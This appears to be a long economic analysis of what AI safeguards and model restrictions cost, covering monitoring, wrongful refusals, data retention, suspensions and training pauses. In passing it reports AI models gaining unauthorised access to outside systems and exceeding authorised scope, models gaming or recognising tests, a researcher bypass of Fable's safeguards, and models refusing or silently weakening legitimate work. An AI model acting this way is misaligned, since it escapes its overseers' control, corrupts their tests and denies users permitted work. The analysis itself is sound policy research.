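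Refusal rates also miss answers that a safeguard weakens without the user's knowledge. Anthropic first used some invisible safeguards on Fable because it could aim them more narrowly and ship them sooner, with very few false positives. It later apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. The research platform alphaXiv had objected that a scientist who gets a silently weakened answer cannot tell whether the idea failed, the code failed or the provider interfered. That scientist may spend days checking the result, whereas a visible refusal would have shown the cause immediately.

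### Turning a refusal rate into money

The cost of wrongful refusals to users is

cost = N × r × (v − a),

where N is the number of requests, r the share wrongly blocked, v what the answer would have been worth to the user, and a what the user recovers some other way, after allowing for the time that takes.

Suppose a security firm sends 10,000 requests a month and the filter wrongly blocks 8 percent, or 800. Each blocked answer would have saved an engineer 20 minutes, worth $20 at $60 an hour. The firm's loss depends heavily on what the engineer does after a block.

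| What the engineer does | Time lost | Loss per request | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the weaker model's answer and corrects it | 4 minutes | $4 | $3,200 |
| Asks a rival's model | 5 minutes | $5 | $4,000 |
| Does the work by hand | 20 minutes | $20 | $16,000 |

At the same refusal rate, a developer that blocks requests outright costs this firm five times as much as one that passes them to a slightly weaker model.

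Public figures allow a very rough estimate of the Fable 5 spending affected by mistaken switches. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $17 billion. *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, an International Business Times article relaying Financial Times reporting, put Fable 5 at about 11 percent of business spending on Anthropic's products, based on 70,000 companies that use the payments firm Ramp. If those companies are typical, customers spent about $1.9 billion on Fable 5 in the quarter. If 5 percent of that went on sessions with a switch, and half the switches were mistaken, about $47 million went on sessions with a mistaken switch.

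Customers lost about $9 million if Opus 4.8 recovered 80 percent of the value and the work was worth only what they paid for it. They lost about $140 million if they recovered nothing and the work was worth three times its price. The two inputs that matter most, the share of switches that were mistaken and how much the work was worth, are guesses.

The sum also leaves out people who stop asking. A biologist who has been refused three times may take all her questions elsewhere, which lowers the measured refusal rate. The sum excludes outsiders too, such as the customers of a company whose security team could not test a fix in time.

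### Waiting time

Checks add waiting time when they have to finish before the user sees a result. A filter on the request can run while the main model starts its answer, which hides most of the delay. A filter that must read the whole answer before releasing it makes the user wait until the model has finished writing. Developers can avoid this by checking the answer as the model writes it, but then the user may read part of an answer before the filter stops it.

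Deciding when to check is harder for agents because they act as well as write. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a one-hour task. If a monitor holds each call for 2 seconds, the task takes almost 7 minutes longer, or 11 percent. Checking calls afterward adds no delay, but the monitor may find damage only after it has happened. A developer could hold only the risky calls for a slower check, but if 10 calls wait 30 seconds each, the task still takes 5 minutes longer.

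The cost of a delay depends on whether anyone is waiting. Adding seven minutes to an overnight job costs almost nothing, but the same delay costs $7 if an engineer paid $60 an hour waits for it. The average delay can also be misleading, because it stays small even if one task in a thousand needs approval from someone who is asleep and that customer loses a night.

### Staff for review and incidents

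The cost of human review is the number of alerts times the minutes each one takes times the reviewer's pay per minute. OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, few enough for a handful of people to review. But a public chat service that handled 100 million conversations a day and flagged one in 10,000 for human review would give reviewers 10,000 cases a day. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours of work a day, or just over 200 people on eight-hour shifts. At $100 an hour, including overheads, they would cost about $61 million a year. Halving the false alarms would nearly halve the bill, so the savings in wages can cover the cost of a better classifier.

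Some of this labour is moving to customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which software sends its warnings to the customer, whose own staff review them. Many regulated firms wanted this because rules limit who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have clearance. The arrangement reduces what Anthropic spends on review and adds to the workload of the banks and law firms.

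Incidents bring irregular costs. After Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, it began an in-depth analysis and planned an independent review with METR. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning to investors, in its prospectus, that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". A developer can budget for such costs by multiplying each one by its probability, so a 10 percent yearly chance of a $500 million withdrawal would count as $50 million a year. Not all of that is a cost of supervision, because a seller who supervised nothing would still pay to respond to incidents, though it would pay less, partly because it would leave more of the harm with the victims.

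### Testing before release

Besides computing, testing requires expert time and test material, and the material can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, had been asked for a harder security test built on serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on the test, and each flaw becomes less useful for testing once someone publishes it.

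Developers' current spending on testing is a poor guide to what adequate testing would cost. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one access point with a usage cap, so they cannot run large tests in the time available. Models also cheat more and increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the same amount of testing yields less information than it did. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. A longer test delays the release, and that delay usually costs far more than the testers' fees. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues for testing during training instead, because a misaligned model can do harm before release. That would shorten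 the delay, but developers would have to give outsiders access much earlier.

### Customers who refuse data retention

Some monitoring works only if the developer keeps records. An attacker can split a job into many harmless-looking tasks across several accounts, and a check that reads each exchange and then discards it will not connect them. Stolen customer credentials are also hard to detect without a record of normal use. For these reasons, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and promised not to train on them.

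Anthropic's data retention rule had no opt-out and overrode contracts that some businesses had already negotiated for zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A bank whose supplier stores data has to notify its own customers, amend contracts and audit another set of systems. Anthropic predicted in a report that the policy would "be unpopular" and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors did not follow, and OpenAI announced its own zero-retention arrangement in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

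*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 26 prospectus also discusses Fable's retention problems. Revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, after 145 percent in the second, and Mowshowitz attributes the weak quarter to these problems, users' dislike of several Opus models, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Analysts and investors attribute Fable's slow uptake mainly to its high price and to cheaper models being good enough. The government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable for part of June. Because so many other things reduced Fable's sales, nobody can work out the cost of the retention rule from them.

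A cleaner measure would compare customers who had zero-retention contracts before June with those who did not. Both groups faced the same prices and the same rivals, so a gap in how quickly they adopted Fable would mostly reflect the rule. Anthropic could calculate this from its own records. The loss would still be smaller than the missing Fable sales, because eligible customers could keep using earlier Claude models with nothing retained. If a customer spends $1 million on Opus when she would have spent $1.4 million on Fable, Anthropic loses $400,000 in revenue, less what it saves on computing. It would also lose the $1 million only if she left altogether.

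In September Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and in late November it began rolling out an early version. Customers must still keep the records for 30 days, but they can use their own cloud storage and encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic doesn't charge for it and expects the storage fees to be immaterial. An executive told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working on the replacement with customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

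The remaining drawback is some lost protection. Anthropic gets an alert but cannot see the data behind it, and the customer decides what to do. That works well when someone has stolen a bank's credentials but badly when the customer is the culprit, which is unlikely for a large bank. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the new system was ready, so for those months it gave up the cross-session monitoring it had called necessary.

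### Supervision as a selling point

Businesses will pay for some supervision because they want it themselves. Companies have long monitored their own staff for insider threats, and Anthropic's customers asked for help extending that monitoring to AI agents. An alert that an employee's credentials have leaked protects the customer at least as much as the public. One firm that advised on the new safeguards said they let it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it could not before. Profit from such sales offsets the cost of supervision. If monitoring costs a developer $150 million a year and each extra dollar of sales leaves 50 cents after serving costs, monitoring pays for itself once it brings in $300 million a year in extra sales.

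The customers' praise should be discounted somewhat because Anthropic chose and published it. Most of it is for customers' control over their own data, and those customers were welcoming the end of a burden that Anthropic's monitoring had created in June. Removing that burden recovers lost sales but doesn't show that safety wins new ones. A better test would be whether customers choose a supervised model over an unsupervised one of equal capability and price, or pay more for it.

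Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported. More than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue had come from models less than six months old. A company that depends so heavily on new models could lose more from falling a few months behind than it gains from customers who value the safeguards.

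## What does it cost to withhold or restrict a model?

When a developer restricts a model, it loses sales, and its customers do some work worse, later or not at all. No bill records these losses, so estimating them means working out what people would have done with the model and what they did instead.

### Calculating the loss

The loss from a restriction is

loss = t × (V − A) + K,

where t is the number of days it lasts, V is the daily value of the blocked uses to customers and the developer together, and A is the daily value that the next-best available model supplies for the same uses. K is the one-off cost of switching to that model and back. V and A both include consumer surplus and sellers' profit.

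Suppose a developer suspends a model for 30 days, and its customers move partly to its older models and partly to rivals.

| $ million | Per day before | Per day during the suspension | Change over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' surplus | 5 | 3.5 | −45 |
| Developer's profit | 3 | 1 | −60 |
| Rivals' profit | 0 | 1.5 | +45 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | −60 |

The suspension costs $60 million, plus whatever customers spend adapting their software to another model. An estimate that ignored the alternative models would be $240 million. The developer's loss equals the total here only because rivals happen to gain exactly what customers lose.

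A, the value that alternatives supply, is the hardest quantity to measure, and the result is very sensitive to it. The alternatives in the table supply 75 percent of the suspended model's value. If they supplied 95 percent, the loss would fall from $60 million to $12 million. The formula also leaves out people outside the transaction. Suspending the model may make them safer by keeping thieves from using it, but it may also make them less safe by keeping defenders from using it.

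The length of a restriction is easy to establish for a suspension, but harder for a delayed release because later models may be delayed too. If a model is released a month late and the next one still arrives on its original date, customers lose one month of the new model's improvement over the old one. If every later model also slips by a month, they lose a month of each generation's improvement.

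### Estimating the loss from revenue

A developer's revenue is the easiest figure to get. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a day without any Claude sales would, on average, have put at most about $90 million of revenue at risk. But revenue counts only what customers paid, which is less than the product was worth to them. It also usually covers all of a company's models, and it can fall during a restriction for unrelated reasons.

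Restricting a model normally reduces profit by less than it reduces revenue, because serving fewer customers saves money. The saving may be small at Anthropic, which must pay for much of its computing capacity even if customers use less of it than expected, The Indian Express reported. In that case, profit falls by nearly as much as revenue unless the developer can put the chips to another use.

### Asking users what they would accept

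Consumer surplus doesn't appear in anyone's accounts, so economists estimate it by asking people what payment they would accept to give up a product. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got about $97 billion in surplus from generative AI in 2024. They compared this with roughly $7 billion in US revenue at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. On those figures, the sellers received about 7 percent of the total, so a developer that counted only its own lost sales would miss most of what consumers lost.

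Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, repeated the exercise with larger samples of US adults. They offered each person one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. They estimated the average monthly value per user from the share who refused each sum, then multiplied it by the number of users and by 12 to get an annual total. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?* tracks the results and adds a survey from July 2026.

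| Survey | Average value per user per month | US users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly below March | Up since March | $183 billion |

Users differ widely in how much they value AI. In March 2026 half of users would have given it up for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500. The estimate caps each person's value at $500, so those 12 percent account for about $60 of the $124.50 average, and would account for more without the cap. Restricting these users' access therefore costs far more per person than the average.

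The answers are hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up, and people who join online surveys may be keener on AI than other people. The researchers also left out what AI is worth to employers, which matters because businesses buy much of what the leading developers sell.

The main weakness in using these figures to estimate the cost of a restriction is that the researchers asked about losing every AI tool at once. Blocking one model leaves the others available, and the average respondent used 2.6 tools. At the July 2026 rate, a month without any AI tools would cost US users about $15 billion. Claude users were 18.7 percent of the March sample, so their share would be about $2.9 billion if they valued AI as much as everyone else. Losing only Claude for a month would cost them about $290 million if other tools supplied 90 percent of that value, and $1.4 billion if they supplied half.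 Asking people how much money they would accept to give up one named model while keeping the rest would narrow this range considerably.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Sudden bans let economists observe what people do when they lose a model. The best-studied ban dates from 2023 and involved a much weaker product than today's models. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. Because the ban was abrupt and applied to one country, researchers could compare Italians with people in similar countries before and after it.

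*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studies Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing about 1,800 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France. Its main measure of output is whether a user published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 percent published one on an average day. In the first two business days of the ban, the rate for those in Italy fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the others, which is the source of the much-quoted finding that output dropped by about 50 percent. The effect disappeared over the next three business days. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

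Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the quick recovery to users getting around the ban. They used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italian search and network traffic would have been without it. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 percentage points higher than estimated on Google's relative scale. Over the week, the number of people using bridges, hard-to-block entry points to the anonymising network Tor, rose by roughly a tenth.

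Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied more than 36,000 users and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because they stopped spending time on ChatGPT's mistakes. However, Italian users overall resolved fewer reported problems in their code. The 50 percent figure is therefore not a good basis for estimating what a ban costs.

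Both papers covered only a few working days, but *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, by 6.4 percent, and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Contrary to the 2024 paper, it found that novices gained the most productivity from access. If a developer costs $60 an hour and works 160 hours over four weeks, a 6.4 percent loss is worth about $610. This conversion is rough because public activity on GitHub is an imperfect measure of paid work.

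Investors reacted far more strongly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares of less exposed firms. Lost work can't explain a gap that large, because a firm worth 20 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.4 percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors may have feared a longer or wider ban, or something else may have hurt the more exposed firms at the same time.

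A comparable block would probably cause larger losses now than the Italian evidence suggests. ChatGPT was only five months old when Italy blocked it, other coding tools such as GitHub Copilot still worked, and people could get round the ban with a VPN. A VPN would not get round a restriction to vetted organisations, because the developer checks who the customer is as well as where they are.

### Limited access

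Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, and did the same with the less filtered Mythos 5 in June 2026. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI and Google now also reserve their strongest security versions for vetted users, so what businesses can buy is "a step behind what the labs know their models can do".

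Withholding a whole model from the public blocks harmless uses, such as ordinary programming, along with the dangerous ones. Anthropic restored most of the harmless uses when it released Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5. After that, outsiders mainly lacked Mythos 5's advantage over the next-best model in the filtered subjects.

A shortage of chips reduces what a developer loses by withholding a model, because the chips can serve other customers instead. According to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, OpenAI claimed in a memo sent just after Anthropic unveiled Mythos that it had more computing capacity than Anthropic (1.9 gigawatts against 1.4 in 2025) and that "compute is now a product constraint". OpenAI had an interest in making the comparison, but Anthropic has also told investors that it lacks enough computing to meet demand. If a dollar spent on serving would bring in $9 from Mythos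 and $7 from the Claude models already on sale, withholding Mythos would cost Anthropic $2 for each dollar of computing it would have used. It is unknown how many organisations outside the programme would have paid for Mythos, or how much.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company halted much of Astra's training to strengthen safeguards, although Astra wasn't involved in the break-in. In August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might be dangerous enough at hacking to need even tighter safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the halt and partly because of extra safety work. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the delay was voluntary.

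When Astra went on sale in September, OpenAI limited its most advanced security features to a small group of testers, including the US government, and planned to admit more defenders later. Other defenders could still use the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they went without Astra's improvements over Sol, which were large for security work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra produced working attacks far more often than Sol and wrote far fewer tokens.

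Some defenders turn to open-weight models instead. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to defend itself in July after commercial models had failed it. The writer's team also asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of its open-source project. One stopped early and the other wanted to hand the work to a weaker model, so the team switched to an open-weight model. When this happens, the developer loses the sale, but the defender loses only some time and any difference in quality between the models. Nobody has counted how many defenders switch, or how many have the skill to run an open-weight model themselves.

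### Suspension

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that an order from the US Department of Commerce took Fable 5 off the market on June 12, 2026, three days after its launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The order also covered Mythos 5, and some US organisations regained access to it after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public was without Fable 5 for 19 days, although *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the standoff at two weeks.

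Anthropic has published no estimate of the loss, but later figures allow a rough one. Fable 5's estimated third-quarter sales of $1.9 billion come to about $21 million a day, or about $390 million over the 19 days of missing sales. If customers moved 80 percent of that spending to other Claude models, Anthropic lost about $80 million in revenue. The actual loss could be higher if customers use a new model more heavily in its first weeks than later, or lower if they take months to adopt it. Customers probably lost little by switching, since few can have rebuilt their systems around a model in three days.

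Much of the loss came from the lack of a nationality check, since the order covered only foreign nationals. If two-thirds of Fable's use came from Americans, a working check would have avoided two-thirds of the loss. Anthropic would have had to pay for the check and ask more of its customers, but it could have reused the check the next time.

The suspension may have prevented little harm. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the risk, though it says government researchers who tested its safeguards found them extraordinarily strong. Some of the suspension's drawbacks also lasted beyond its 19 days. The filter Anthropic added before the relaunch blocks more harmless requests, and foreign customers now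 know that an American order can cut them off overnight. A cautious foreign buyer might therefore pay for a second supplier for years, an expense that an estimate based on three weeks of sales would miss.

### Shelving

OpenAI restricted GPT-6.1 Astra more than its predecessor. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

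The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 is the future value that customers and OpenAI gave up. Because GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, that cost is the difference in value between the two versions until a successor arrives. OpenAI could also use the chips that would have served GPT-6.1 for its other models, and apply whatever it learned from the failure to the next one. The money already spent on developing GPT-6.1 is not part of the cost, because OpenAI would have spent it either way.

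Even that difference may overstate the cost of safety, because a seller with no interest in safety might also have held back a model that goes beyond its instructions, or sold less of it than its test scores suggest. Outsiders can't estimate the remaining loss without knowing how much better GPT-6.1 was at customers' work and how long the gap lasted.

### Paused training

A pause in training takes nothing away from customers immediately, and they lose out only if it delays a later model. Meanwhile, the developer must use its chips and researchers for something else or leave them idle.

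After discovering the Hugging Face breach on July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for its training runs, then restored it with more restrictions. The general pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, and some smaller experiments were still paused on September 1. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not put a price on them.

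OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the best evidence on how restricting a model affected the use of chips. On August 7, OpenAI required all work on Astra to move to more secure environments. Over the following week, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

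If Astra-class models had a share x of the chips, these percentages imply that 0.172 × (1 − x) = 0.85 × 0.592 × x, so x is about 25 percent. Out of every 100 chips, Astra work lost about 15, other models gained about 13, and total use fell by only about 2. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the computing "moved rather than stopped".

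The chips OpenAI moved were worth less to it in their new use, or it would have used them that way already. If work on other models was worth 80 percent as much per chip, OpenAI lost a fifth of the value of 13 chips and all the value of 2, or about 5 percent of the value of its reinforcement learning that week. This estimate excludes the delay to Astra itself and the earlier, more general interruption after July 20. OpenAI describes that interruption as a sharp decline, and most of the Astra-class runs during it were tests of the new safeguards.

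Because the chips moved to other work, the restriction cost OpenAI less but also did less to slow the company down. The shift did no harm if the purpose was to keep Astra in secure environments until OpenAI understood it better. But it worked against any broader aim of giving safety research time to catch up with models in general, because most of the computing went to making other models more capable.

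Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its October prospectus disclosed that it had suspended some security tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning after four of its models reached real outside systems during those tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company also delayed pre-training, the first and largest round of training, of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its models and intellectual property from theft.

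Not all of that month counts as a safety cost, because a developer that cared only about profit would also have spent some time keeping its models from competitors.

Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of revenue in a recent quarter. If competitors keep to their schedules, a month's delay could therefore take away about a sixth of the period in which a model earns the most. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic shortened later stages of training to catch up, or used the chips for other research during the pause, as OpenAI did.

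## When is supervision cheaper than restriction?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paid for monitoring and for delays in 2026, but those costs alone do not show which policy was the better buy, because the two prevent different amounts of harm. A fair comparison adds the harm that still happens under each policy:

total cost = the policy's own cost + expected harm × (1 − the share of harm it prevents).

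Expected harm is the sum of the harms the model could cause in a year under the unrestricted baseline, each multiplied by its probability. The total counts everyone's gains and losses, so sales that move to a rival don't change it.

A policy that prevents nearly all harm can still cost more than it is worth. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), a critique of AI policymaking, uses the term "free lunch" fallacy for proposals that overlook their own costs. Its example is a Chinese rule on generative AI, which it interprets as a zero-risk standard so strict that chatbots would refuse many legitimate requests.

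### The break-even point

In an invented example, a class of use is worth $4 billion a year to customers and sellers together and has an expected harm of $3 billion a year. Supervision prevents half the harm and costs $150 million in computing, a figure a developer would get from an overhead calculation, plus $40 million in wrongful refusals. Restricting the model to vetted users prevents 70 percent of the harm but shuts out 70 percent of the value, or $2.8 billion. Other models replace 60 percent of that lost value, so the net loss is $1.12 billion.

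| $ million a year | Unrestricted | Supervision | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Lost use, after substitutes | 0 | 0 | 1,120 |
| Harm that still happens | 3,000 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,690 | 2,020 |

Restriction prevents $600 million more harm than supervision but costs $930 million more, so supervision is cheaper by $330 million.

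Restriction gains ground as harm grows. If H is expected harm in billions of dollars, supervision totals 0.19 + 0.5H and restriction totals 1.12 + 0.3H. The two are equal when 0.2H = 0.93, which gives H = 4.65. In general,

break-even harm = (R − S) / (r − s),

where S and R are the own costs of supervision and restriction, and s and r are the shares of harm they prevent. Above $4.65 billion a year, restriction is the cheaper of the two. Supervision itself is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it costs, which happens once harm exceeds 0.19 / 0.5, or $380 million.

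### The assumptions that matter most

The table below changes one assumption at a time by 20 percent in the direction that favours restriction. The last column gives the value of that assumption at which supervision and restriction would cost the same, with harm at $3 billion.

| Assumption | Example | Break-even harm after the change | Equal totals at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that restriction prevents | 70% | $2.74 billion | 81% |
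| Lost value that other models replace | 60% | $2.97 billion | 72% |
| Harm that supervision prevents | 50% | $3.10 billion | 39% |
| Value of the uses | $4 billion | $3.53 billion | $2.82 billion |
| Value that restriction shuts out | 70% | $3.53 billion | 49% |
| Wrongful refusals | $40 million | $4.61 billion | $370 million |
| Computing for supervision | $150 million | $4.50 billion | $480 million |

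Computing is the cost that developers most often publish, but it would have to more than triple to change the answer. The two prevention shares matter most, because the break-even formula divides by the difference between them. If restriction prevented 60 percent of the harm instead of 70, the difference would halve and the break-even would double to $9.3 billion. If it prevented only 50 percent, restriction would not be cheaper at any level of harm. With harm at $3 billion, each percentage point of prevention avoids $30 million of harm, so an error of seven points in either share changes the result by more than the whole cost of supervision.

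The comparison also depends heavily on the share of lost value that other models replace. But a higher share also means that restriction prevents less harm, because rivals that let honest customers carry on working will let some attackers carry on too. If rivals replace 80 percent of the lost value, restriction's own cost falls to $560 million and its total to $1.46 billion, which is less than supervision's total. But if the same rivals also cut the harm that restriction prevents from 70 to 50 percent, its total is $2.06 billion, and supervision is cheaper at any level of harm.

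### Dividing the uses and combining the measures

A developer can restrict the most dangerous uses in a class and supervise the rest. In the example, if each policy's own costs rise in proportion to use, restriction is cheaper than supervision when expected harm exceeds about $1.16 per dollar of value. Suppose a tenth of the uses, worth $400 million, causes $2 billion of the $3 billion in harm. Restricting that tenth costs $112 million and leaves $600 million of harm, while supervising the rest costs $171 million and leaves $500 million. If the developer can tell which tenth is dangerous, the total is about $1.38 billion, compared with $1.69 billion for supervising everything.

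The economists Acemoglu and Lensman reached a similar conclusion about whole industries in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their theoretical model, a regulator can improve on a free market by letting sectors with low potential damage use a new technology freely and delaying its use in the riskiest sectors until the danger looks smaller.

A developer can also supervise the customers it has vetted. If restriction and supervision work independently, together they leave 15 percent of the harm (half of 30 percent). Supervising the remaining 30 percent of use costs $57 million, which brings the total to $1.63 billion, slightly less than the total for supervision alone. Restriction without supervision is never the cheapest policy in this example, because supervising the remaining users saves more than it costs whenever harm exceeds $380 million.

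The assumption of independence favors the combination, though, because an attacker who can pass identity checks or steal a vetted account is probably also better at fooling a monitor. If the combination prevented 75 percent of the harm instead of 85, it would cost $1.93 billion, and supervision alone would be cheaper. Tests of one measure at a time can't show how much the two overlap.

### Unmeasured effectiveness

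Published tests of safeguards don't measure the share of harm prevented. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers let 4.4 percent of synthetic attacks through, but a real attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, someone who makes ten has a 36 percent chance of getting through at least once. On the other hand, some attackers who get an answer will fail to do anything with it. OpenAI's comparison of its access tiers doesn't measure the share of harm prevented either.

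The benefit of a delay is just as uncertain. Developers often justify delays by saying they allow more time for safety research, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of such research reduces the danger. Gan, an economist, models a developer that divides its computing among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. In the model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI and to ensure that no advance in capability arrives more than 12 months late.

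Gan's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development runs at full speed for 18 months. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Even with all computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months left before the deadline. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

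One policy spends a year purely on safety research, then repeats the original development schedule while putting all spare computing into more safety research. It works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If research is as productive as assumed, a shorter initial research period is enough, and customers lose 4.1 percent. Gan presents these figures as consequences of the forecasters' judgments, not as estimates, but they show how valuable it would be to measure the productivity of safety research more accurately.

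### Rare and enormous harms

An expected harm of $3 billion a year can come from thousands of small frauds or from a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the formula gives the same result for both. A developer can estimate losses from fraud using past cases, but the disaster has never happened. For the disaster, the break-even of $4.65 billion corresponds to a yearly probability of 0.465 percent, so choosing between supervision and restriction depends on distinguishing a 0.3 percent chance from a 0.5 percent chance.

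Once deaths are given a dollar value, the risk must be estimated even more precisely. US policymakers value existing lives at around $10 million each, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). If a model added a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for each of about 340 million Americans, the expected harm would be 340 deaths, or $3.4 billion. At 1.4 in a million, restriction would become the cheaper policy.

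Jones applies the same arithmetic to AI as a whole. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how effective the spending is. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models AI takeover and economic growth, also finds that reducing the risk of catastrophe is worth paying for even if it is unlikely. Both results support spending more on safety, but neither helps a developer choose between monitors and restrictions.

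The estimate of expected harm may keep growing as the analyst includes larger disasters. Suppose a $10 billion disaster has a 1 percent yearly chance, and each tenfold increase in damage makes a disaster five times less likely. The $10 billion disaster adds $100 million to expected harm, the $100 billion one adds $200 million, and each further step adds twice as much as the one before. The total is $1.5 billion if the analyst stops at $10 trillion disasters, $3.1 billion at $100 trillion, and $6.3 billion at $1,000 trillion, which is past the break-even.

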